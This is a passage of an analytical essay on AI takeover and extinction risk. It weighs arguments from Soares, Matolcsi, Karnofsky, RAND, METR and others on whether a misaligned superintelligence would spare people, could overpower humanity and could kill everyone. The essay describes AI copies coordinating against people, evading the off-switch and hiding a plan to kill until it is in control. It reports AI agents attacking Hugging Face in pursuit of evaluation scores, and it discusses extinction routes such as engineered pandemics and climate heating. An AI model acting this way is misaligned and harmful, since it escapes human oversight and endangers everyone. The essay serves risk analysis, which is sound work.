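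A related argument, evidential cooperation in large worlds, doesn't depend on predictions. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents who reason much as the AI does. The AI's decision to help others is evidence that agents like it are deciding the same, and some of them will be helping it. Christiano thinks this is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares says the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has tried to look at it closely.

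Soares has a more detailed answer to acausal trade. An agent in such a trade cooperates because its partner's choice depends on its own, not out of friendliness. If its partner is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the rock will cooperate whatever the agent does, so the agent does best to take what it can. Humans who release an AI without being able to tell whether it will keep its side of a bargain are in the rock's position. To be proper trading partners, they would have to understand its mind well enough to release it only if it would keep its side. He thinks that anyone who could do that could probably build an aligned AI instead.

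This is a good reply to the hope that humans could strike such a bargain themselves, but it doesn't rule out a bargain made by more capable beings elsewhere. Soares replies that such beings would have better uses for their resources. If they want flourishing civilisations, they can build them where they already have control, which takes less than trading with a paperclip maker for part of its territory. He also sees no reason why they would choose to save us over building giant gold obelisks. He grants that some beings elsewhere may be willing to give us some nice things, and that it is hard to guess how much.

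### An AI that might be in a simulation

Matolcsi proposes that the compensation should come from humans in worlds where things turned out better. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history branches, and in some branches humans may build an aligned superintelligence. He wants those humans to run many simulations of societies like ours on the brink of superintelligence, detailed enough that a newly powerful AI couldn't tell them from reality.

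If an AI takes over in one of the simulations, the humans watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, avoid harming people, and change its own code so that it will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years, all before it becomes smart enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the humans give it ten planets in the real universe, and if it fails, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

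An AI that had really taken over would have to consider whether it was in a simulation run to test it. Suppose humans avoid a takeover in 1 per cent of branches and run 1,000 simulations in each. For every 99 real AIs that take over, there would be 1,000 simulated ones, so the AI should think it about 91 per cent likely that it is simulated. If it gives up one planet by sparing people in reality and gains ten by sparing them in a simulation, it gains about nine on average by sparing them.

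Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

The total resources that successful humans spend on rewards matter more than the number of simulations. Let *p* be the share of branches in which humans succeed, *s* the share of their resources they spend on rewards, and *c* the share of its resources the AI gives up by sparing people in the other branches. If the AI weighs all branches together, it gains by sparing people when *p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *c*. Matolcsi admits that sparing people may delay the AI rather than deprive it of a planet, so the table sets *c* to 10⁻⁸, his figure for a year's delay.

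| Share of branches in which humans succeed | Share of their resources they must spend |
|---|---|
| 50% | one part in 100 million |
| 10% | one part in 11 million |
| 1% | one part in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | one part in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | all of it |

He thinks that people could easily raise one part in ten million. That would be enough if humans succeed in more than about 9 per cent of branches. If sparing humans delays the AI by only a month and there are no expanding aliens, success in one branch in 6,000 would be enough.

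Soares doubts that the share is nearly that large. He says that someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance needn't think it succeeds in 20 per cent of branches, because the outcome may already be nearly fixed. If success needed 75 lucky coin tosses, it would happen in about one branch in 4 × 10²², and everything the survivors could offer the AI would be worth less to it than a single star. Matolcsi replies that the relevant share is the share of civilisations broadly like ours that succeed, counting from perhaps 200 years ago instead of today. This is a reasonable answer, since odds as long as Soares's would then require humanity's failure to have been almost certain even 200 years ago.

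Soares also expects an AI to recognise that it is in the real world, because this contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run. It might, for example, check how the stock market reacted to its trades. Matolcsi accepts this for simulations we could build now, but not for those built by our descendants, who could use the resources of whole galaxies and could also tamper with the AI's sensors or reasoning.

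An AI that suspected it was in a simulation would still have to guess what the simulators wanted. Soares sees no reason to expect them to reward kindness to humans instead of, say, filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks humanity's descendants would be the most obvious candidates, because few others would care about Earth at this particular moment, but he lists the variety of possible simulators among the ways his plan could fail. Redwood Research notes that people or AIs might commit to simulating reward-seeking AIs to influence them. An AI that spared humans because a simulator might reward it could therefore respond just as readily to someone who wanted humans extinct.

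One reader of Matolcsi's essay objected that a victorious AI could run simulations too. If AIs win in most branches, they would have far more resources than humans, and could make a young AI confident that it was free to do as it liked. The reader concluded that simulations add nothing to ordinary bargaining, in which a side with a small chance of winning gets a small share. Matolcsi mostly agrees if the AI reasons ideally, but he would run the simulations anyway, because they take few resources and the first AI to take over might reason more crudely. The inequality above doesn't depend on counting simulations, so this objection doesn't affect it.

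Another reader doubted that successful humans would keep the promise, and compared it to a child's vow to spend their adult fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thinks the adult would usually keep the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. But the AI would have to allow for broken promises, so if it thought there was a 50% chance that humans would keep theirs, they would have to offer twice as much.

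Neither slight concern nor outside payment would do much to protect people during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward for every death, but admits that it would still use nuclear weapons if they brought it closer to ruling the world. If sparing everyone is worth a ten-millionth of its resources to the AI, it does better to kill them whenever that raises its chance of winning by more than about one in ten million. According to Redwood Research, human survival would have to be one of the AI's top priorities to greatly reduce deaths from the takeover. Whether an AI that cared only slightly would kill people therefore depends on how much they threatened it and how much killing them would help it win.

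## Whether a superintelligence could overpower humanity

The more power people have relative to an AI, the more dangerous they are to it, and the more it would gain by killing them. Premise 5 requires the AI to have a decisive advantage, a lead in power large enough to override all opposition. It could have this advantage without killing everyone.

### Intelligence and human dominance

An old argument compares people with other animals. People are weaker than chimpanzees and slower than horses, yet people and their livestock now make up about 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals. People achieved this by planning, making tools and working together in large groups. If an AI surpassed people in intelligence by as much as people surpass chimpanzees, and it wanted a different world from the one people want, people would be as powerless to stop it as chimpanzees are to stop people.

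However, humans have had brains about the size of ours for some 300,000 years and were rare for most of that time. Their power came from knowledge that built up over generations and from cooperation between strangers. A genius who grew up alone in a forest probably wouldn't even invent the bow. So raw intelligence wasn't enough, and the human case doesn't show how quickly a more intelligent species would take over.

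This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI would start with most of what people have ever written down and could pass on whatever it learned without having to teach anyone.

### Speed, copying and coordination

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the speed of machine thought. The switches in computer chips flip far faster than neurons typically fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in less than nine hours. If a government took a week to agree on a response, the machine would have the equivalent of 19 years to think.

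Switching speed is only a loose guide to thinking speed, because one thought may take an enormous number of switches. Today's models write much faster than people, but the one that used robot arms to stand bottles upright took minutes to do what a person can do in seconds.

Copying is a less speculative advantage for AI. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and training a second takes just as long, but developers can train an AI once and then run as many copies as they have computers for. But copies share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will probably fool them all, and they will tend to make the same strategic mistakes.

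Copies of an AI might also coordinate unusually well. Human conspiracies often fail because members want different things and someone reveals the plan. Copies that all wanted the same outcome in the world would not have that problem, but copies of a reward-seeker would have little reason to cooperate.

### How a lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a set of "cognitive superpowers", which Holden Karnofsky summarises in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. They are abilities to improve AI, plan, persuade, hack, invent and make money, all far beyond human level. An AI would not need all of them at first, because each helps it get the others. For example, it could use money to buy computing power for more research.

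Bostrom also asks whether one project could get so far ahead that no other could resist it. The answer depends on the doubling time, as it does for the rival AIs' industries. If two projects follow the same path six months apart, a shorter doubling time puts the first one further ahead.

| Time for capability to double | How far ahead the leader is |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
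| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

If the leader and its rival grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. A small lead becomes enormous only if growth speeds up, which is why much of the dispute about power is about whether AI will speed up its own development.

A large lead also has to last long enough for someone to use it. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom attributes this partly to human leaders having scruples, doubting their chances and needing to persuade colleagues, restraints that a single AI might lack. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any country's lead in AI short-lived. Such espionage would help rival governments, but it would also put copies of a dangerous system in more hands.

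### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AIs could defeat humanity without any superpowers. He assumes only that each AI can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and estimates how many such AIs there might be.

Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that a running copy uses 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run it for

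10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years.

This means roughly 300 million copies working for a year each, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If they ran around the clock instead of 2,000 hours a year, they would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion people.

The answer is sensitive to how much computing power a copy needs.

| Operations per second for one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
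|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.2 million |

Even the last figure is larger than the active and reserve forces of the United States. Karnofsky also treats it as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could find ways to run more copies on each.

Today's prices suggest that good AI labour may not be so cheap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, and one in ten used at least $23,000. At $2,400 a day each, 300 million AI workers would cost about $260 trillion a year, more than twice world output. This overstates the cost, because one researcher's bill pays for many agents and the price of any given ability has been falling quickly. Still, the argument depends on the price of running a capable AI, which Karnofsky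 had to guess.

Greater numbers don't guarantee greater strength either. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine hundreds of millions of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He is right that we should worry about them, though we would have the advantage of being physically present on Earth.

### Acting without a body

Most powerful people act through others. A chief executive rarely touches the machines in the company's factories, and a general rarely fires a gun. An AI could likewise earn money by selling its work, pay people to act for it, and operate equipment connected to a network.

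Companies might voluntarily give a superintelligence much of this reach. Karnofsky expects businesses to build AI into the whole economy because it is profitable, and to let it run cars, robots and perhaps military drones. On this account, people would put AIs in positions of control, so the AIs would not have to fight for them. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026) describes a growing debate over whether people who built a superintelligence could avoid handing it power, even if they wanted to.

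An AI that works through people needs their cooperation. Workers can refuse orders, banks can freeze accounts, and engineers can cut the power to a data centre. Karnofsky concedes that the off-switch would make things harder for AIs, but he expects a large enough population of them to find some way to be safe from it. This is one of the weaker steps in his argument, since the AIs' success would depend on how soon people noticed and how willing they were to act. People would probably become less willing over time, because switching off the world's AI would go from a nuisance to a catastrophe as hospitals, banks and food deliveries came to run on it.

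### What AI could do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for the longest task the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on difficult new tasks with checkable answers, and that this was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, the time horizon would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in just under two years.

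Many of the original tasks left out things that matter in a struggle for power. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that they involved no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and that few made models manage scarce resources or punished mistakes heavily. An AI trying to seize power would face all three, including opponents trying to stop it.

Succeeding half the time is of little use in a plan with many steps, because ten steps in a row would all succeed only about once in a thousand attempts. An AI can retry a failed software task, but a failed attack would put people on guard.

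METR has also started testing judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which may explain the gap.

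AI's task horizons are shorter in records of real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside the labs to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. He put it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which are respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on benchmarks. Closing a 33-fold gap would take five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. But Naam finds that the horizon at OpenAI has been growing much more slowly than benchmark trends predict, so the gap is widening. Even so, OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October.

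Mathematics shows how good AI has become at reasoning. In November 2026 Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But mathematics is an especially favorable setting for an AI, because it needs no laboratory, nobody is trying to prevent the proof, and a computer can confirm the result.

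As Kraus notes, Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, can solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends, and it goes on to destroy humanity. A real system can now solve the Riemann hypothesis but still needs a human partner for much ordinary research, so one ability can evidently be far more advanced than the rest.

Some results of pure reasoning reach the outside world quickly. In early December 2026, after AI companies told the US government about weaknesses they had found in encryption now in use, three federal bodies issued a joint statement on the advances. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to codes designed to withstand quantum computers (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*, 2026). Encryption protects bank transfers and military messages, so an AI that broke it first and kept this secret would have gained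 real power. In this case, people directed the research and reported the results.

AI has also become very good at finding flaws in software. More than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, so the number exploited has roughly doubled. Defenders can use the same tools, but fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

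### Is intelligence the same as power?

Kraus objects that even a superhuman AI might fail to overthrow humanity because "intelligence is not the same as power". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this point in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people have gained power over the centuries through better technology, since their brains have hardly changed. They see AI as one more technology, so they think an AI should be compared with people who also have AI.

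They also doubt that superhuman ability would help much in some of the areas that matter most. Political events depend heavily on chance, so they expect AI to forecast them little better than trained people do. They expect AI to have a similarly small advantage in persuading people to act against their own interests.

People disagree about how much greater intelligence would help in a struggle for power, and games show why. A superintelligence could only draw with a careful child at noughts and crosses, but the best human chess player has no chance against a program on a phone. A struggle for power resembles both games in some ways. Luck and missing information limit what intelligence can achieve, but the number of possible moves is enormous, and new technology keeps adding more. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity facing a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern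 army. The cavalry would lose however skilfully it fought, because the modern army would have options the cavalry had never heard of.

Chess also suggests that people equipped with AI might not keep an advantage over AI alone. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a strong player working with a program could beat the program alone, but today's programs gain little, if anything, from human help. If power struggles went the same way, a human army advised by AI would be slower than an army run by AI, and people would come under pressure to hand over control. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison also assumes that the AI on our side does what we ask, which depends on alignment.

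The fact that the most powerful people are seldom the cleverest doesn't tell us much about a superintelligence, because differences in intelligence among people are small compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger when applied to an AI only somewhat more capable than people, which would have few options that skilled people lacked.

### Experiments, factories and institutions

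Thinking faster doesn't make the rest of the world go faster. Suppose a new technology takes ten years to develop, eight of them spent thinking and two waiting for experiments. An AI that thought 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in three days, but would still need two years for the experiments, so the whole project would go only five times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments. It could learn more from existing data, use better simulations, and design things with enough margin to work despite the remaining uncertainty. It would also use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. If this cut the two years of waiting to six months, the project would go 20 times faster. Kraus accepts that the gains could be very large, but thinks inventing microscopic self-replicating factories might still be hard, especially for an only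 moderately superhuman AI.

Factories and institutions are slow too. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. But more than half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

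Delays like these protect people only if the AI is in a hurry or if people use the time. A patient AI could wait for factories to be built, and companies would be building many of them anyway. Its need for human workers and the limits of today's robots would also hold it back. Slow institutions could even help the AI, since institutions also decide whether to restrict it.

### Does AI speed up its own development?

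A small lead becomes decisive only if AI improves faster as it gets better at improving itself. The main objection is that research gets harder over time because people find the easy ideas first. By one estimate, doubling the number of components on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), Thorstad makes diminishing returns central to his argument that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are implausible.

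In a simple model, AI does all the research on AI, each doubling of its ability doubles the amount of research it does in a month, and the first doubling takes a year.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 10 years |
| 3 times | 18 months | 113 years |

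Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more, even though the researchers keep getting better. Thorstad and the people who expect an explosion could therefore agree that research gets harder and still disagree about whether progress will accelerate, because that depends on how much harder it gets.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. In a standard economic formula that weights researchers and experiments equally, doubling the researchers without adding computing power makes progress only 1.4 times faster. The dividing line in the table then falls from 2 to about 1.4, and the case in the first row no longer accelerates. The formula also weakens Karnofsky's argument from numbers, since 1,000 times as many researchers with the same computers would make progress only about 32 times as fast.

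In late 2026 the labs' own records began to provide evidence that AI was speeding up AI development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (likely range 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, and that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

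In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Suppose 60 per cent of a lab's progress comes from better algorithms and 40 per cent from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.7 times as fast for total progress to double. If researchers and experiments are weighted equally, this takes about seven times (2.7²) as much research labour. Allowing for problems getting harder, Cotra estimates that the boost is now about tenfold. Anthropic staff who use the company's best internal model put the boost at about 12-fold on average.

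Cotra, who works at METR, concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She says such systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

The evidence for the speed-up is less firm than the headline suggests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic also removed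 METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check it.

Other labs have found less acceleration. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, according to Mother Jones. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant speed-up in AI research, although AI was writing more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that DeepMind's index of Gemini's abilities had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30 per cent faster, but the difference could be chance. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed human work, and people still chose research directions, designed experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the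 company attributed to more investment and computing power.

Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI models helping to build their successors had driven the lab's recent leap in capabilities. He also said that Google would keep people in charge of the process because of the risk of losing control (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the two don't contradict each other, because an increase too small to distinguish from chance may still be real, and Google had released newer models since Argon.

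On this evidence, AI is speeding up AI research by an amount that differs between labs and is hard to measure. None of it shows that an intelligence explosion is under way, but labs are now trying to measure in their own data the growth that Thorstad finds implausible.

### AIs that defend people

A misaligned superintelligence would probably not be the only powerful AI in the world. Kraus suggests that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by then and some could monitor the others. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if nobody knows how to align AIs, these agents would side with each other and leave people out. Karnofsky similarly thinks that a balance of power among companies and governments would not help if the AIs they relied on were willing to coordinate against people. Kraus answers that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

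The risk depends heavily on whether different AIs tend to be misaligned together. Suppose five companies each build a superintelligence, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, all five will be misaligned in only about one in 400 cases. If misalignment has a common cause, such as a flaw in a training method that every company uses, the chance that all five are misaligned could be as high as 30 per cent. Companies do use similar methods, so the true figure is probably well above one in 400.

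Independence would not guarantee safety either. In the example there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one of the five was misaligned, so the usual result would be a contest between aligned and misaligned AIs. The aligned AIs would have to protect people, who can be hurt in ways that AIs cannot, and keep within limits that their opponents ignored. But they could operate openly, with the support of governments, armies and courts.

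Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied to the AI 2027 scenario in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. In the discussion of that reply, Yudkowsky doubts that people would build the defences in time. He asks why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of delusions that AI chatbots had encouraged. This example supports him, but software security is a partial counterexample, because developers have been using AI to look for flaws before attackers find them. They have found thousands and now have to repair them, which is slower.

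### Failed attempts as warnings

An AI too weak to win might try anyway, and the failure would alert everyone. Kraus thinks the book's story depends on people ignoring such warnings. In the story, the makers of the AI, Sable, do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks. Kraus calls this implausible in a world that has lived with ever more capable AI for years.

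Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would stop the danger in time. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless uprisings but join in quickly once they see a real chance of success. An AI that planned well would also wait for a real chance. The failed attempts people saw would come mainly from AIs that planned badly or misjudged their strength, and a period without them might mean only that the AIs had become more careful.

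However, there may be many chances for a mistake. If five generations of misaligned AI came before one that could win, and each had a 20 per cent chance of making a visible attempt, there would be about a two-thirds chance that people saw at least one attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that even if people learned from every failure, they would be learning from AIs too weak to kill them, and the methods that worked on those AIs might not work on the first one that could. They compare relying on those methods to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus objects that they never explain why they expect such a sharp difference between the weaker AIs and the first one able to kill people. If AIs improve gradually, each generation will be a fairly good guide to the next.

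People have already had some warnings. In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mother Jones cites the attack as an example of models putting high evaluation scores ahead of what their designers wanted. After the year's hacking incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September, much of it after the attack. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks" therefore looks too sweeping, although Google DeepMind released four new Gemini models that autumn after backing the slowdown.

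## Whether it could kill everyone

An AI could defeat humanity without killing everyone. Human conquerors usually stop killing once their opponents give up, and most of the defeated live on under new rulers. To cause extinction, the AI would have to keep killing until nobody was left, and the last few thousand people could be much harder to kill than the rest.

A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 830,000 alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, thinks the species could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disaster could spare no more than one person in 1.7 million.

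Critch and Tsimerman (2025) draw the line less strictly, classifying ways in which AI could lead to the death of "all or almost all humans". That suits people who want to prevent both outcomes, but it includes events that could leave enough survivors for humanity to recover.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

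Vermeer and colleagues found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They considered an AI that a government had put into the chain of command, one that deceived the people with authority to launch, and one that broke into the control systems, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length. Even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads went off, there would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Farmland and pasture cover about 48 million square kilometres, or 4,000 for every warhead. The researchers therefore expect some people to survive. A CNN report, republished as Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, repeats the common belief that nuclear weapons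 could kill all human life.

The team was less reassuring about disease. They thought a deliberately engineered pandemic might kill nearly everyone it reached. But isolated communities would close themselves off, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. The power stations and data centres the AI ran on would also fail as their workers died. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but did not rule it out.

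Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, is more sceptical. He said in the CNN report on Scripps News that such a design would probably not work, because if it did, designing drugs would be very easy. He added that laws and police already control the supplies an attacker would need.

Heating the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. People could survive ordinary climate change by retreating to the poles, but much more potent greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. Heat would also reach everyone, whereas a plague has to reach people one by one. Vermeer and colleagues accepted that this was "a true extinction threat". But they found AI's role unclear, and whoever made the gases would have to hide the work from everyone else.

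RAND researchers concluded in the 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of causing it, control over key physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help it while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. They thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

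They concluded that extinction would be immensely challenging to bring about but not out of the question. A 2026 Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, reports that they thought such threats probably should be ruled out. That goes further than the study, which found one method that could kill everyone and couldn't exclude another.

### What changes once an AI is in control

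The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that the RAND team asked whether a single method could kill everyone, when an AI would be more likely to take control first, which requires far fewer deaths. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and led the country to surrender. (About 2,000 Dutch soldiers had also died in the preceding days, but the total was still a tiny share of the population.) Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

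The Dutch surrendered because most of them expected to live. People who knew that surrender meant death would have little reason to give up, so an AI that planned to kill everyone would have to conceal its plan until it was safely in control. But the occupation that followed supports the Observatory's argument. The Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, using the country's own population registers and with help from its officials. Thousands of others survived in hiding, but the occupiers had only five years to look for them.

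A reader objected that losing control to an AI doesn't make nuclear weapons more able to wipe out humanity, and that RAND had deliberately limited its study to the methods. This is a fair defence on nuclear weapons but a weaker one on the climate scenario, where the plotter needs secrecy only because other people would intervene. An AI that already ruled the world could heat the planet openly, so a takeover would remove a major obstacle to the one method that the RAND team thought could kill everyone.

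The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that human researchers thought of. Soares made a similar point in the CNN report that Scripps News republished. He said he isn't worried about an AI taking our nuclear weapons, but about one that could start with almost nothing and develop its own, or something more advanced. This argument is a good reason not to treat the RAND study as proof of safety, but it can't show that a better method exists. Xing dismisses such appeals to an unfathomable intelligence as "handwaving".

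### Three routes to extinction

An AI could cause extinction by a sudden strike, by hunting down survivors after winning, or by making Earth uninhabitable without attacking anyone. The obstacles described in the RAND study apply very differently to each.

| Route | Dispersal | Survivors | Human resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden strike | A serious obstacle, because the strike must reach almost everyone | Could hide, rebuild or disable the AI | A serious obstacle if people detect the preparations or enough of them survive |
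| Hunting down survivors | Slows the search | Last only if their numbers grow faster than the AI kills them | A minor obstacle, because the AI has already won |
| Loss of a habitable Earth | No protection, because everyone depends on the same climate and Sun | Could last only in sealed shelters with their own power | Matters only while people can still stop the expansion |

A sudden strike is the hardest way to kill everyone. Vermeer and colleagues note that a capable attacker might combine methods, so that no single method had to reach everyone. If three methods each missed 1 per cent of people, at random and independently, only about 8,300 people would escape all three. But who survived would not depend only on chance. The same remote islanders or submarine crews might escape every time, so the real number could be far higher.

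*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI without robots could kill everyone along with itself, but could not rule a world without people. Only an AI that wanted humans gone more than it wanted to survive would have reason to kill everyone before it had robots.

Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would make a sudden strike harder, but they would offer little protection from an AI that had already taken over, because it would control the chemical plants and the surveillance systems.

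An AI that had already won could search for survivors slowly. Suppose 800,000 people survived and the AI killed a tenth of them each year. If their numbers would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, the last would die after about 160 years. The population would grow if the AI killed fewer than about one in 50 a year.

Small populations might also die out without any further attack. According to the RAND study, even a viable group of survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, says that some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

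The weak point of this route is motive, because a secure AI would have little to fear from a few scattered survivors. It would have reason to spend a century hunting them only if it preferred a world without people for its own sake or they still threatened something it cared about.

An AI could make Earth uninhabitable without wanting anyone dead. Soares told CNN, in the same report on Scripps News, that if escaped AIs wanted more computers and had no reason to build people a safe habitat, then by default they would "transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". Waste heat or the loss of sunlight could do this. The RAND study concluded that extinction would not be plausible unless somebody intended it. That is reasonable for the three methods it examined, in a world that people still run, but it doesn't cover an AI-run industry that keeps growing and heating the planet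 when people can no longer stop it.

A few people might try to outlast such a change in sealed shelters. Growing food under lamps takes roughly 10 kilowatts per person, so 5,000 people would need about 50 megawatts, which a small nuclear reactor could supply. They would also need decades of spare parts and protection from the heat, and the AI would have to leave the shelter alone. Nobody has built anything like this, so even people in the most remote places would probably die soon after everyone else.

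Compared with a sudden strike, this route depends less on unknown weapons and more on how far the AI wants to expand and whether it cares enough about people to leave them a refuge.

### The order of events in two scenarios

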